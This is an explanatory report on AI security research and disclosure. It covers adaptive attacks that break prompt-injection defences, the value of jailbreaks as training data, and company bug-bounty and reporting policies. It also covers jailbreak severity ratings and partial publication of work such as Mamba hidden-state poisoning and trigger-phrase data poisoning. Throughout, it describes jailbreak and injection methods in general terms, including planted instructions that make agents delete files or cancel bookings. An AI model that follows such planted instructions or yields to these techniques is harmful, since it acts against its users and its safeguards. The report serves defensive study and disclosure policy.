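| Screens text with a separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
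| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues used automated methods for most of these results. In one, a language model suggested changes to an attack and a search program kept the most promising versions. In another, a language model revised its attacks based on earlier failures. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defences and tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

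Secrecy would have given only limited protection to MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and if the model tries to take any of the same actions, MELON attributes them to planted instructions. On Llama-3.3-70B, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time using no information about this method and 95% of the time using full details from the paper and code, a difference of 19 percentage points. This is one defence on one model, and secrecy might protect others better.

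These tests are harsher than what most products face. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their program could see a filter's confidence scores when attacking it, whereas the known attackers in Google's reports mostly relied on simple cover stories. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. A 90% success rate in their tests therefore doesn't mean that 90% of real attacks would succeed. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

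Nasr and colleagues admit that people could misuse their automated attacks, but argue that withholding the research would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They have an obvious interest in defending their own paper, but anyone who had read only the papers introducing these defences would have believed that several stopped nearly all attacks.

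Their results also show why a large collection of published prompts is of limited use for testing. Developers learn that a defence has a problem if it fails against the prompts, but if it passes, they learn only that it stops those prompts. To find out more, they need the methods behind the attacks and people willing to adapt them.

Such testing takes substantial resources. Nasr and colleagues calculate that the search introduced by Zou's team uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one string of 20 tokens. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that many researchers would lack the resources or incentive to test other people's defences on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported such tests eight months later, but its team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most university groups would struggle to run similar tests.

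### Attacks as training material

Developers can use published jailbreaks to teach a model what to refuse. Researchers usually judge a jailbreak by how often it works, which isn't the same as how much it would help a developer. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure that help directly by building defences from different combinations of attacks and giving each defended model a safety score.

They divided the credit among the attacks using the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. An attack's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it to the attacks already included, averaged over every possible order of adding them.

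In a hypothetical example with two attacks, A and B, a model's safety score is 0.2 with no defence, 0.6 with a defence built from A, 0.5 with one built from B, and 0.7 with one built from both.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| B joins first | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

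The two values add up to 0.5, the whole improvement from 0.2 to 0.7. A and B together improve the model by less than the sum of their separate gains (0.4 + 0.3) because the model learns some of the same things from both.

Twenty attacks can form more than a million combinations, and each would require a new defence and a new set of tests. So Zhou and colleagues measured a sample of combinations and trained a small program to predict the rest. In one experiment, they retrained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and the program's predictions from 200 measured combinations correlated closely (0.91) with the real scores of 100 others.

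In a simpler experiment, they ranked ten types of attack on Llama-3-8B by success rate on the undefended model, then by how safe the model became with a defence built from each attack alone. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

| Attack | Success rate | Safety score of a defence built from it | Rank by safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
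| Computer-generated string | 62% | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play attacks never worked on this model, yet examples of them produced the second-best defence. If this is typical, developers who collect only the most successful attacks are missing useful material, and papers about failed attacks could still help them.

But this evidence is thin. With only ten attacks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. The safety scores of the first and seventh attacks differ by less than 0.06, so the rankings make small differences look large. Instead of retraining the model, Zhou and colleagues put examples of the attacks into its prompt, which is quicker and cheaper but may favour different examples.

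Success rates were more useful in another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They again put examples in the prompt, now for Ministral-3-8B, and included a penalty for refusing harmless requests. Without a defence, the model scored 0.196. Choosing the four attacks with the highest success rates raised the score to 0.861, compared with 0.534 for a random choice and 0.940 for their method. With only two attacks, however, choosing by success rate gave 0.572, slightly worse than choosing at random.

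A model with a good safety score may also fail against an attacker who adapts. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained models on examples of attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates of at least 96% against all three. Research on image recognition suggests a better approach, which is to generate new attacks throughout training, aimed at the model as it changes. Developers need a method they can run repeatedly to do this, so a published method may again be more useful than a list of prompts. This approach takes much more computation for a language model, because finding good attacks takes so long.

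### Checking what companies say

Customers usually have to take an AI company's word for how well its product resists attack. Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, is proprietary, so outsiders can't read its code as Tramèr and colleagues did with the defences they broke. Outsiders can still attack it, and the result reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* gives customers a reason to add other protection.

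Published attacks also reveal facts that companies have chosen not to release. Carlini and colleagues' paper revealed the sizes of Ada and Babbage, which OpenAI had never confirmed. Nasr's work on ChatGPT showed that the model had memorised personal information, a fact nobody could have learned from its ordinary answers.

The outside researchers who do these checks are often not fully independent. Many of those who extracted ChatGPT's training data worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Rivalry may motivate such a team to look for flaws, but it may also affect which company's flaws it looks for. Google DeepMind staff also helped break Google's own Model Armor, so a team's employer doesn't always determine what it attacks. Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics are better placed to be impartial because they have no product to protect.

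However, academics still need access to the models. Carlini and colleagues extracted weights only from models that OpenAI had given them permission to attack, and they left one number out of their paper at OpenAI's request. Bug bounties cover only what the company includes. Because hosted models change, Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies offer researchers fixed versions for a guaranteed period so that a second team can repeat a test.

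### The case against more jailbreak papers

These examples don't show that the typical jailbreak paper is useful. In a post for ICLR Blogposts, the AI security researcher Javier Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers teach very little. He compares the field to ImageNet, a collection of images on which research groups competed to make small gains in accuracy. A typical jailbreak paper slightly changes a method that already works and reports a success rate that is, say, 5% higher.

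Researchers already know that role-play and encoded text can get past a model's refusals, so Rando sees little value in showing that another story or code works too. He says the same about papers that slightly change a blocked attack and report that it works again, since everyone knows that blocking the original attack didn't fix the underlying weakness. As evidence that small improvements matter little, he points out that researchers still test models with the original search by Zou's team rather than its slightly better successors.

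The calculation by Zhou and colleagues can help explain why similar attacks are of little use. Suppose that a new role-play jailbreak teaches a model the same thing as an older one, and that either of them raises its safety score from 0.2 to 0.6. Using both also gives 0.6. Developers who already have the old jailbreak gain nothing from the new one, even though the Shapley value splits the gain of 0.4 equally and gives each attack 0.2. They should judge a new paper by how much it adds to the attacks already available, which can be much less than its Shapley value.

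Schwinn and colleagues also argue that researchers often can't tell whether they are making progress. Harm is hard to define, and some tests combine unrelated kinds of harm. A test might count copying a protected text as a security failure even when the developer never tried to prevent it. The language models that usually judge the answers are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. If the judge or the target is a hosted model, an unreported change to it can also alter the success rate.

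Schwinn and colleagues recommend simpler goals. For instance, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular input, then challenge researchers to find that input. Everyone would know that a solution exists and could agree on whether somebody had found it. The group would also like more research on open models, where other teams can repeat the experiment, and less competition to break the newest commercial product.

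They raise the main objection to this plan themselves. Real products combine a model with filters, monitoring and other software, and an attacker may get around all of them in a way that a simple puzzle would never reveal. People have discovered important weaknesses by playing with real systems. For example, they found that putting harmful requests in the past tense got past the refusals of many leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. AI systems may also improve so quickly that the answers to a simplified problem are out of date before anyone can use them.

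Rando reports that some colleagues responded to his argument by saying that researchers can't easily judge the importance of their own work and that reviewers should help. He agrees, but still thinks authors should first ask themselves whether their work is important. Others said that small projects bring in newcomers who may later make larger discoveries. He largely accepts this too, but would prefer newcomers to learn on problems where their work could make more difference.

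For defenders, the most important reply is that AI products have become harder to break. Rando agrees that they have, but thinks most of the improvement comes from the many extra components around closed models. Every system has still failed against some attack, and it is harder to find out why attacks succeed when systems are closed. The added protection is valuable to users even if researchers learn little from it. But small jailbreak papers may not have caused the improvement, since companies had other reasons to add filters and monitoring.

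Rando's objection seems right about papers that report only a slightly higher success rate. Defenders learn little from them, while attackers gain another option. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest one exception, because even a weak attack may be good training material if it exposes something that existing examples don't. An author who claims this benefit should measure it by adding the new attack to the training data of a defence already trained on the old ones.

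Rando's own tests favour papers that break a defence that its developers claim is robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of product. *The Attacker Moves Second* passes the first test even though its methods are mostly old. The work on ChatGPT's training data and the theft of a model's last layer pass the second. Schwinn and colleagues would add that other people must be able to check the result, which usually means stating the goal precisely and including an experiment on a model that won't change. For example, a paper on coding assistants could show that a planted instruction makes an assistant delete a harmless test file, then identify which permission allowed the deletion.

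## How AI companies receive reports of flaws

A researcher who has shown that a planted instruction can make a coding assistant delete a file still has to reach someone who can change the assistant. AI companies have adopted much of the software industry's routine of private reporting, patching and publication by a deadline. But that routine depends on a flaw behaving the same way every time, belonging to one vendor and disappearing when somebody corrects the code.

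### Finding someone to tell

Piao and colleagues looked for the reporting channels of 264 AI companies, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, the open web, the companies' own sites and *security.txt* files, where websites can name a security contact. They found no channel, not even an email address, for 96 of the companies (36%). They may have overlooked a few, but as they point out, a researcher with a flaw to report would probably also have trouble finding them.

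About 40% of the 264 companies ran a bug bounty, and about 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 companies gave an address for reports and little else. Companies that make models were the most likely to have a reporting channel. Only 8% of them had none, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, whose products may be harder for an outside attacker to reach.

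A company with a reporting channel may not want reports of AI flaws. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them, though. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on a user's machine. A researcher couldn't have known from the policy that Cursor would fix it.

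What happens after a researcher submits a report is harder to study, because the evidence is mostly researchers' own accounts. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes trying to report one kind of jailbreak to three companies. He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. He got no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak, so he emailed Anthropic researchers at addresses he found on their papers. One agreed to pass his report to the relevant teams.

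On 20 May, Rivasseau sent OpenAI a report through its content form and sent Google two reports through Gemini's built-in reporting function. OpenAI replied within days. He gave its support staff a full transcript, and they thanked him and forwarded his findings to the people responsible. He heard nothing back from Google.

The companies' written policies suggested a different result. Piao and colleagues had placed Anthropic and Google among the nine companies that did most to encourage reports of AI flaws, and OpenAI among eight that excluded such flaws from their formal programmes but offered another, unpaid way to report them. This is one researcher's experience, and a prompt reply doesn't prove that the company fixed the flaw promptly. But it does suggest that a company's policy is a poor guide to how its staff will treat a report.

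*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The researchers also tried Google's built-in reporting options. A thumbs-down button lets users label an answer as unsafe, but nobody acknowledges the report. There is a separate form for legal complaints, but Google doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. Neither option lets a researcher describe the method that produced the answer. A company that sees only the answer may be able to block it, but will have to work out for itself how the user got it.

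Personal contacts at AI companies help researchers report flaws, which puts researchers without them at a disadvantage. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, even so, companies dispute how serious a finding is, set the repair timetable themselves and don't guarantee that they will act.

### What companies agree to consider

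A bug bounty's *scope* is the list of products and flaws the company wants reports about. For each type of AI flaw, Piao and colleagues counted how many of the policies that mentioned it accepted it and how many excluded it.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 7 |
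| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The totals are small because most companies mentioned none of these flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of the 11 policies that mentioned them (27%), but only about 1% of all 264 companies had such a policy.

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that do a familiar kind of damage. Flaws they described by their result, such as one customer reading another's data, were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Model extraction is also often in scope, probably because it puts the company's own property at risk.

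Eight vendors excluded certain AI flaws because the researcher couldn't show enough harm, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be "completely infeasible".

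Google's argument about the user's own session follows from how security teams usually think. They look for a victim, and in a jailbreak the user gets what they asked for. Prompt injection fits this pattern much better, because a stranger's text makes the assistant act against its user. Google's reasoning is sound when someone gets a museum chatbot to write about football, but much weaker when the answer could help the user hurt other people.

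Jailbreaks are hard to fix, so a company that paid for every new one could spend its whole budget on variations of one weakness. That is a fair reason to limit payments, but not a good reason to refuse reports. A company can open an unpaid channel for problems it doesn't yet know how to solve, as the eight companies with an alternative route did.

Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws treat them much like other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list as for ordinary software. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

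Policies have also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said clearly that it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for flaws in language models. Piao and colleagues date the first policy on prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to 2020. That date may be wrong, because people began discussing the attack widely only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the paper gives two different months for the policy.

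A company that adopted a policy on AI flaws late may still have accepted reports of them under its general rules or dealt with them internally. Companies have also been catching up quickly. Seven changed their rules on AI flaws in 2023, and at least 20 did so in 2024.

Company policies can change quickly. When Piao and colleagues read OpenAI's rules, the company argued that problems with models didn't suit a bug bounty because nobody could fix them directly, but on 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI problems that cause harm without meeting the usual definition of a security flaw. The programme covers prompt injections that take over somebody's AI agent (a model that can act on the user's behalf), leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its account restrictions.

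OpenAI still excludes general jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a distinct remedy. A researcher who finds a serious weakness with no obvious remedy is therefore unlikely to earn anything from the public programme.

### A flaw that works only some of the time

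The company then has to reproduce the flaw. A bug in ordinary software usually causes the same failure each time the program receives the same input, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An engineer who tries a reported attack a few times without success may conclude that the researcher was mistaken.

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance that n attempts all fail is

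(1 − p)^n

For an attack that works one time in ten, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that a prompt injection work at least 50% of the time. The rule spares its staff from making hundreds of attempts to check a single report, but a short test can still give the wrong result. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and appearing to miss the threshold. One with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of appearing to meet it. With 100 attempts, each error happens less than 3% of the time.

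The bar also excludes some attacks that would be worthwhile for an attacker. If a planted instruction works on only 5% of the assistants that read it, a thief who gets it in front of 1,000 assistants can still expect to take over about 50 of them. A low success rate makes the flaw harder for OpenAI's staff to confirm, but the number of people it could hurt also depends on how many assistants read the instruction.

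A report is easier to check if the researcher gives the number of attempts and successes, the date, the exact model and its settings. The date matters because hosted models change. An attack that worked earlier may fail because the company fixed the flaw, because an unrelated update changed the model's behavior, or by chance.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Companies need to know which reports to deal with first. For ordinary software, many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw's severity based on its characteristics. Jailbreaks have had no common scale, so companies could disagree widely about how serious the same finding was.

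The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
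|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities close to those of the same model without safeguards |
| **Capability scope** | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| **Ease of deployment** | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| **Ease of discovery** | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

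The first two scores measure how bad the consequences could be, and the other two how likely they are. The Forum combines all four into a rating that runs from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how low or high the final rating can go.

This version is a draft. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. It advises people not to rely on the ratings before then.

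A similar scale that Anthropic had drafted in July illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. In December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and valuable. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gains the attacker nothing and ranks at the bottom of the scale, even though the model has done the same thing.

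To apply the Forum's four scores to the present-day case, suppose the jailbreak works only for Log4Shell, a novice can use it, and the wording is all over the internet. It would score 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery. It would also score 0 for capability gain because the attacker gains nothing, and that zero keeps the overall rating down even though the total is 6 out of 12. The Forum still expects the company to deal with the jailbreak through its normal rules and the usual software ratings.

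Anthropic's draft differs in how much it leaves to judgement. The company adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which it can later raise but not lower. It might raise the level if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops immediately.

Publication can change a jailbreak's rating under either scale. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if only a trusted researcher knows it and the maximum if it is already public. A researcher who posts a working prompt therefore raises the flaw's official severity. Publication can also lower the ratings of later findings, because each new public tool raises the standard a jailbreak must beat to count as a gain.

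A rating can thus fall even though nobody has fixed the flaw. This is reasonable if the company only uses ratings to decide what to fix first, since attackers have little use for a jailbreak that does what free tools already do. But using the same ratings to show that the company's safeguards are improving would be misleading.

Who scores the reports also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies grade reports against private criteria and have a reason to grade them leniently, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They want companies to publish the criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. FAR.AI has also started ranking models itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. This cost is easier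 to compare across companies than a severity score, but it doesn't measure how much damage the attacker could then do.

### Repair without a patch

Once a company has accepted a report, someone has to decide how to fix the flaw. Software engineers can correct the code around a model, but changing the model's behaviour may require retraining it, which is a job for different people. Piao and colleagues suggest finding out which department receives the messages researchers send to "AI safety" addresses, since this may determine whether anyone there can act on them.

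Researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Rivasseau calls jailbreaks like his "inherently complex to fix". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They reject Google's claim that such fixes require long-term work, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Both sides may be right, because blocking one attack, as OpenAI did with the extraction of training data, is easier than removing the weakness behind it. A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak should therefore explain whether it tested only the reported wording or also variations on it.

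Flaws in ordinary software usually get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue that users can check against the products they run. Rivasseau notes that jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers and that developers often don't announce them. A customer who reads about a jailbreak in an old paper may have no way to learn whether it still works, except by trying it.

Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds a product on another's model. For example, a researcher might find that a hidden instruction in a hotel review makes a booking site's assistant, which runs on a large developer's model, cancel the user's reservation. The booking site could have required the user's approval for cancellations, and the developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions, so each company can point to a safeguard that only the other could have added.

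The researcher may not know which model the site uses. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors, so the company whose name is on the product is often less prepared for the report. They recommend that application makers either accept reports and forward the relevant ones, or name the AI services they use and direct researchers there. In the hotel example, forwarding alone would not be enough, because the booking site can protect its customers the same day by adding the approval step, while the developer may need months to improve the model.

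When a flaw affects many developers, a report to one company can leave users of the others exposed. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible characters in a text could disrupt their language-processing models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time.

The large developers now have a way to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress report on sharing threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without those figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has little reason to assume the others will hear about it.

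### Private programmes and the right to publish

Companies pay for some jailbreaks, mainly through private programmes. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty into a continuing programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards. It doubled the reward to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal what they learn.

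There is good reason for secrecy here, because someone who copied a working jailbreak of this kind before OpenAI had blocked it could use it to get help with a biological weapon. Software researchers accept temporary secrecy about less dangerous flaws.

Unlike an embargo, however, these agreements may have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms, which cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's bounty for similar jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose flaws without the company's consent, even after it has resolved them. It is also unclear whether participants in either programme may tell another company that its model has the same flaw. If they may not, agreements meant to limit the danger from a flaw could leave the other company's model vulnerable for longer.

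Some researchers stay away from such programmes. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

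Anthropic runs a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. After redeploying its Claude Fable 5 model, it invited researchers to submit these jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without an NDA, and that participants may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The programme began after Rivasseau had sent his, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

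Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two Anthropic programmes to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly made the company suspend Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. That is plausible, but the programmes also cover different subjects. Software flaws become less useful to attackers as people install patches, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous for much longer. This is a reason to keep the model's harmful answers secret indefinitely, but it doesn't justify hiding for years that a jailbreak existed, which company it affected or how long the repair took.

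Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore unsolicited reports because they fear liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents a risk creates a record that injured people could later use to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. This is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't prove that any company left a report unanswered for that reason. Ignoring an email also does little to avoid creating a record, because the researcher keeps a copy.

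### Safe harbour and legal risk

To find a jailbreak, a researcher usually has to ask a model for things that its developer forbids. This can break the terms of use, so the developer might close the researcher's account or take legal action. A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to do either in response to good-faith security testing.

Among the company policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Researchers also get little help working out which laws apply. Just over a third of the policies that didn't mention AI set out legal requirements for testers, and three-quarters of those named no particular law. They typically required researchers to obey all applicable laws, which is hard for someone who doesn't know whether a test is legal.

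A safe harbour normally protects only testing within the programme's scope, so a company that excludes jailbreaks may deny the researcher legal protection as well as a reward. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still gave this as a reason researchers might not feel safe reporting jailbreaks at all, though they gave no example of a company suing someone over a jailbreak report.

A company's promise also can't protect a researcher from legal action by anyone else, including public prosecutors. Many AI agents connect to other firms' services, and a test may affect those too. OpenAI requires anyone who tests such connections under its safety bounty to follow the other firms' terms of service. A change in the law could give broader protection, but without one, a careful researcher has to read several sets of terms before starting.

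Companies have reason to be cautious about promising broad protection to safety researchers. Some of the attackers who pose as students to get help from Gemini would surely claim to be safety researchers if that kept their accounts open. A company can reduce this problem by requiring researchers to register before they test, as OpenAI does in its biology programme. But registration doesn't help someone who discovers a jailbreak by accident, and it lets the company choose who examines its product.

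One possible compromise is to protect people according to what they do with a finding. A company could promise to restore the account of anyone who stopped testing once the flaw was clear, reported it promptly and kept the harmful output private. An attacker who wanted to use the output would gain little from this promise, because reporting the jailbreak would help the company block it.

### One place for every report

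Several researchers have proposed changes to the whole reporting system. Piao and colleagues summarise calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a relay that passes findings along the chain from application to model maker. Longpre and colleagues argued for these measures in 2024 and 2025. Cattell and colleagues (2024) wanted disclosure to cover problems beyond security, such as bias and misuse.

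The wider scope would cover more of the problems that the public notices. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the companies in their study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the share, since a chatbot's offensive answer is more newsworthy than a data leak that was quietly fixed. A broader system would also have to handle complaints that are harder to settle, because engineers can check whether one customer can read another's files but may never agree on whether an answer is biased.

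Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. A researcher would submit a report once, and the clearing house would check the researcher's identity, grade the finding, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish an account of the work and collect a reward funded by the participating companies. Both writers look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from a paid, year-round channel.

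The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of flaws in ordinary software, is a proposed model for handling reports of AI flaws. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to cooperate.

A clearing house would save researchers from having to find the right address, and it could warn companies that an individual researcher would not think to contact. But its files would contain working jailbreaks for many of the most capable models, and a single leak could expose them all. If the companies paid for it, they might also gain influence over how severely it graded their products.

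The hardest question is what the clearing house should do about a company that doesn't respond. Threatening to publish the prompt is a poor option if nobody knows how to fix the jailbreak, because the public would suffer more than the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest regularly publishing statistics on how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. Customers and regulators could use these figures to pressure a slow company without seeing the prompts.

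## Publishing in part: withheld prompts, restricted code and conference rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would publish statistics on jailbreaks but not the prompts. Researchers can withhold parts of their own papers in a similar way: they can describe an attack without the prompts, share the code only with selected people, or publish averages without the underlying results. But the parts most useful to an attacker are often the parts other researchers need to check the work.

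### Releasing everything

Some researchers publish the attack, the code and the data together and explain why. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) did this for an attack on Mamba-based models in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*. Most language models can refer back to every earlier word in a text, but Mamba keeps a running summary, called the hidden state, and updates it as it processes the text. A short planted phrase can overwrite much of this summary, so that the model loses the information that came before.

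In one test, models answered true-or-false questions about the abstracts of scientific papers, with 0 meaning guessing and 1 meaning a perfect score. A small Mamba model scored only 0.242 without an attack and averaged about 0.09 with seven different planted phrases. The same phrases barely affected Jamba-1.7-Mini, a much larger model that combines Mamba with the more common transformer design. But when similar phrases came before a prompt injection, Jamba's score for following the injected instruction rose from 0.49 to 0.74.

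Le Mercier and colleagues argue that developers need to know about the weakness to assess their risk, and that determined attackers could discover it without help. The second point is plausible, because an ordinary chatbot user could write the simpler phrases. However, both reasons support publishing the finding more than publishing the code. The code's main value is that other teams can use it to repeat the experiments. It is released under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose, so the stated restriction to defensive research is only a request.

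The same team has since built a detector for poisoned documents. In tests on job applicants' CVs, it scored 99.3% on a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The detector is a benefit of the research, but the team didn't need to release its code publicly to build it.

Anthropic gave a more specific reason in October 2025, when it published a study of data poisoning with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in their input. Anthropic accepted that the result might encourage attackers but expected defenders to gain more. An attacker has to plant the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Knowing how many documents are enough also doesn't help an attacker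 get them into the training data, which is the harder part. This argument is better than a general appeal to openness because it depends on how this attack works and would fail for many other attacks.

Complete releases also make it easier to build the next attack, because a jailbreak that other researchers can easily reproduce is also easy to reuse in an attack tool. In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined existing jailbreak methods into a tool called UniAttack, which puts several of them into a single prompt. They chose methods that were varied, effective and reproducible. The tool needed between 1.01 and 2.81 queries on average to find a weakness, and the paper includes a public link to it.

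### Keeping the prompts

A common compromise is to publish everything except the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley (*ADVERSA*, 2026) trained a model to attack three commercial chatbots, and it succeeded in four of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. He released the evaluation code, the conversation logs and the judges' scores, but removed the attack prompts, which researchers can request from him. He also withheld the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers".

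This probably doesn't stop many attackers. The paper names the cover stories that worked, and three of the four successes came in the first round, so an attacker wouldn't need a long, carefully planned conversation. Owiredu-Ashley also lists the attacking model among his releases, and it could be more useful than the prompts. In his early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so he trained his own model to avoid these refusals. Anyone with the hardware to run that model can generate new prompts.

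He didn't tell Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publishing, because the cover stories were already well known and he had found no new technical flaw. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with withholding the prompts. If the exact wording adds something dangerous to what is already known, the companies could have used it to improve their models, and otherwise there is little reason to hide it.

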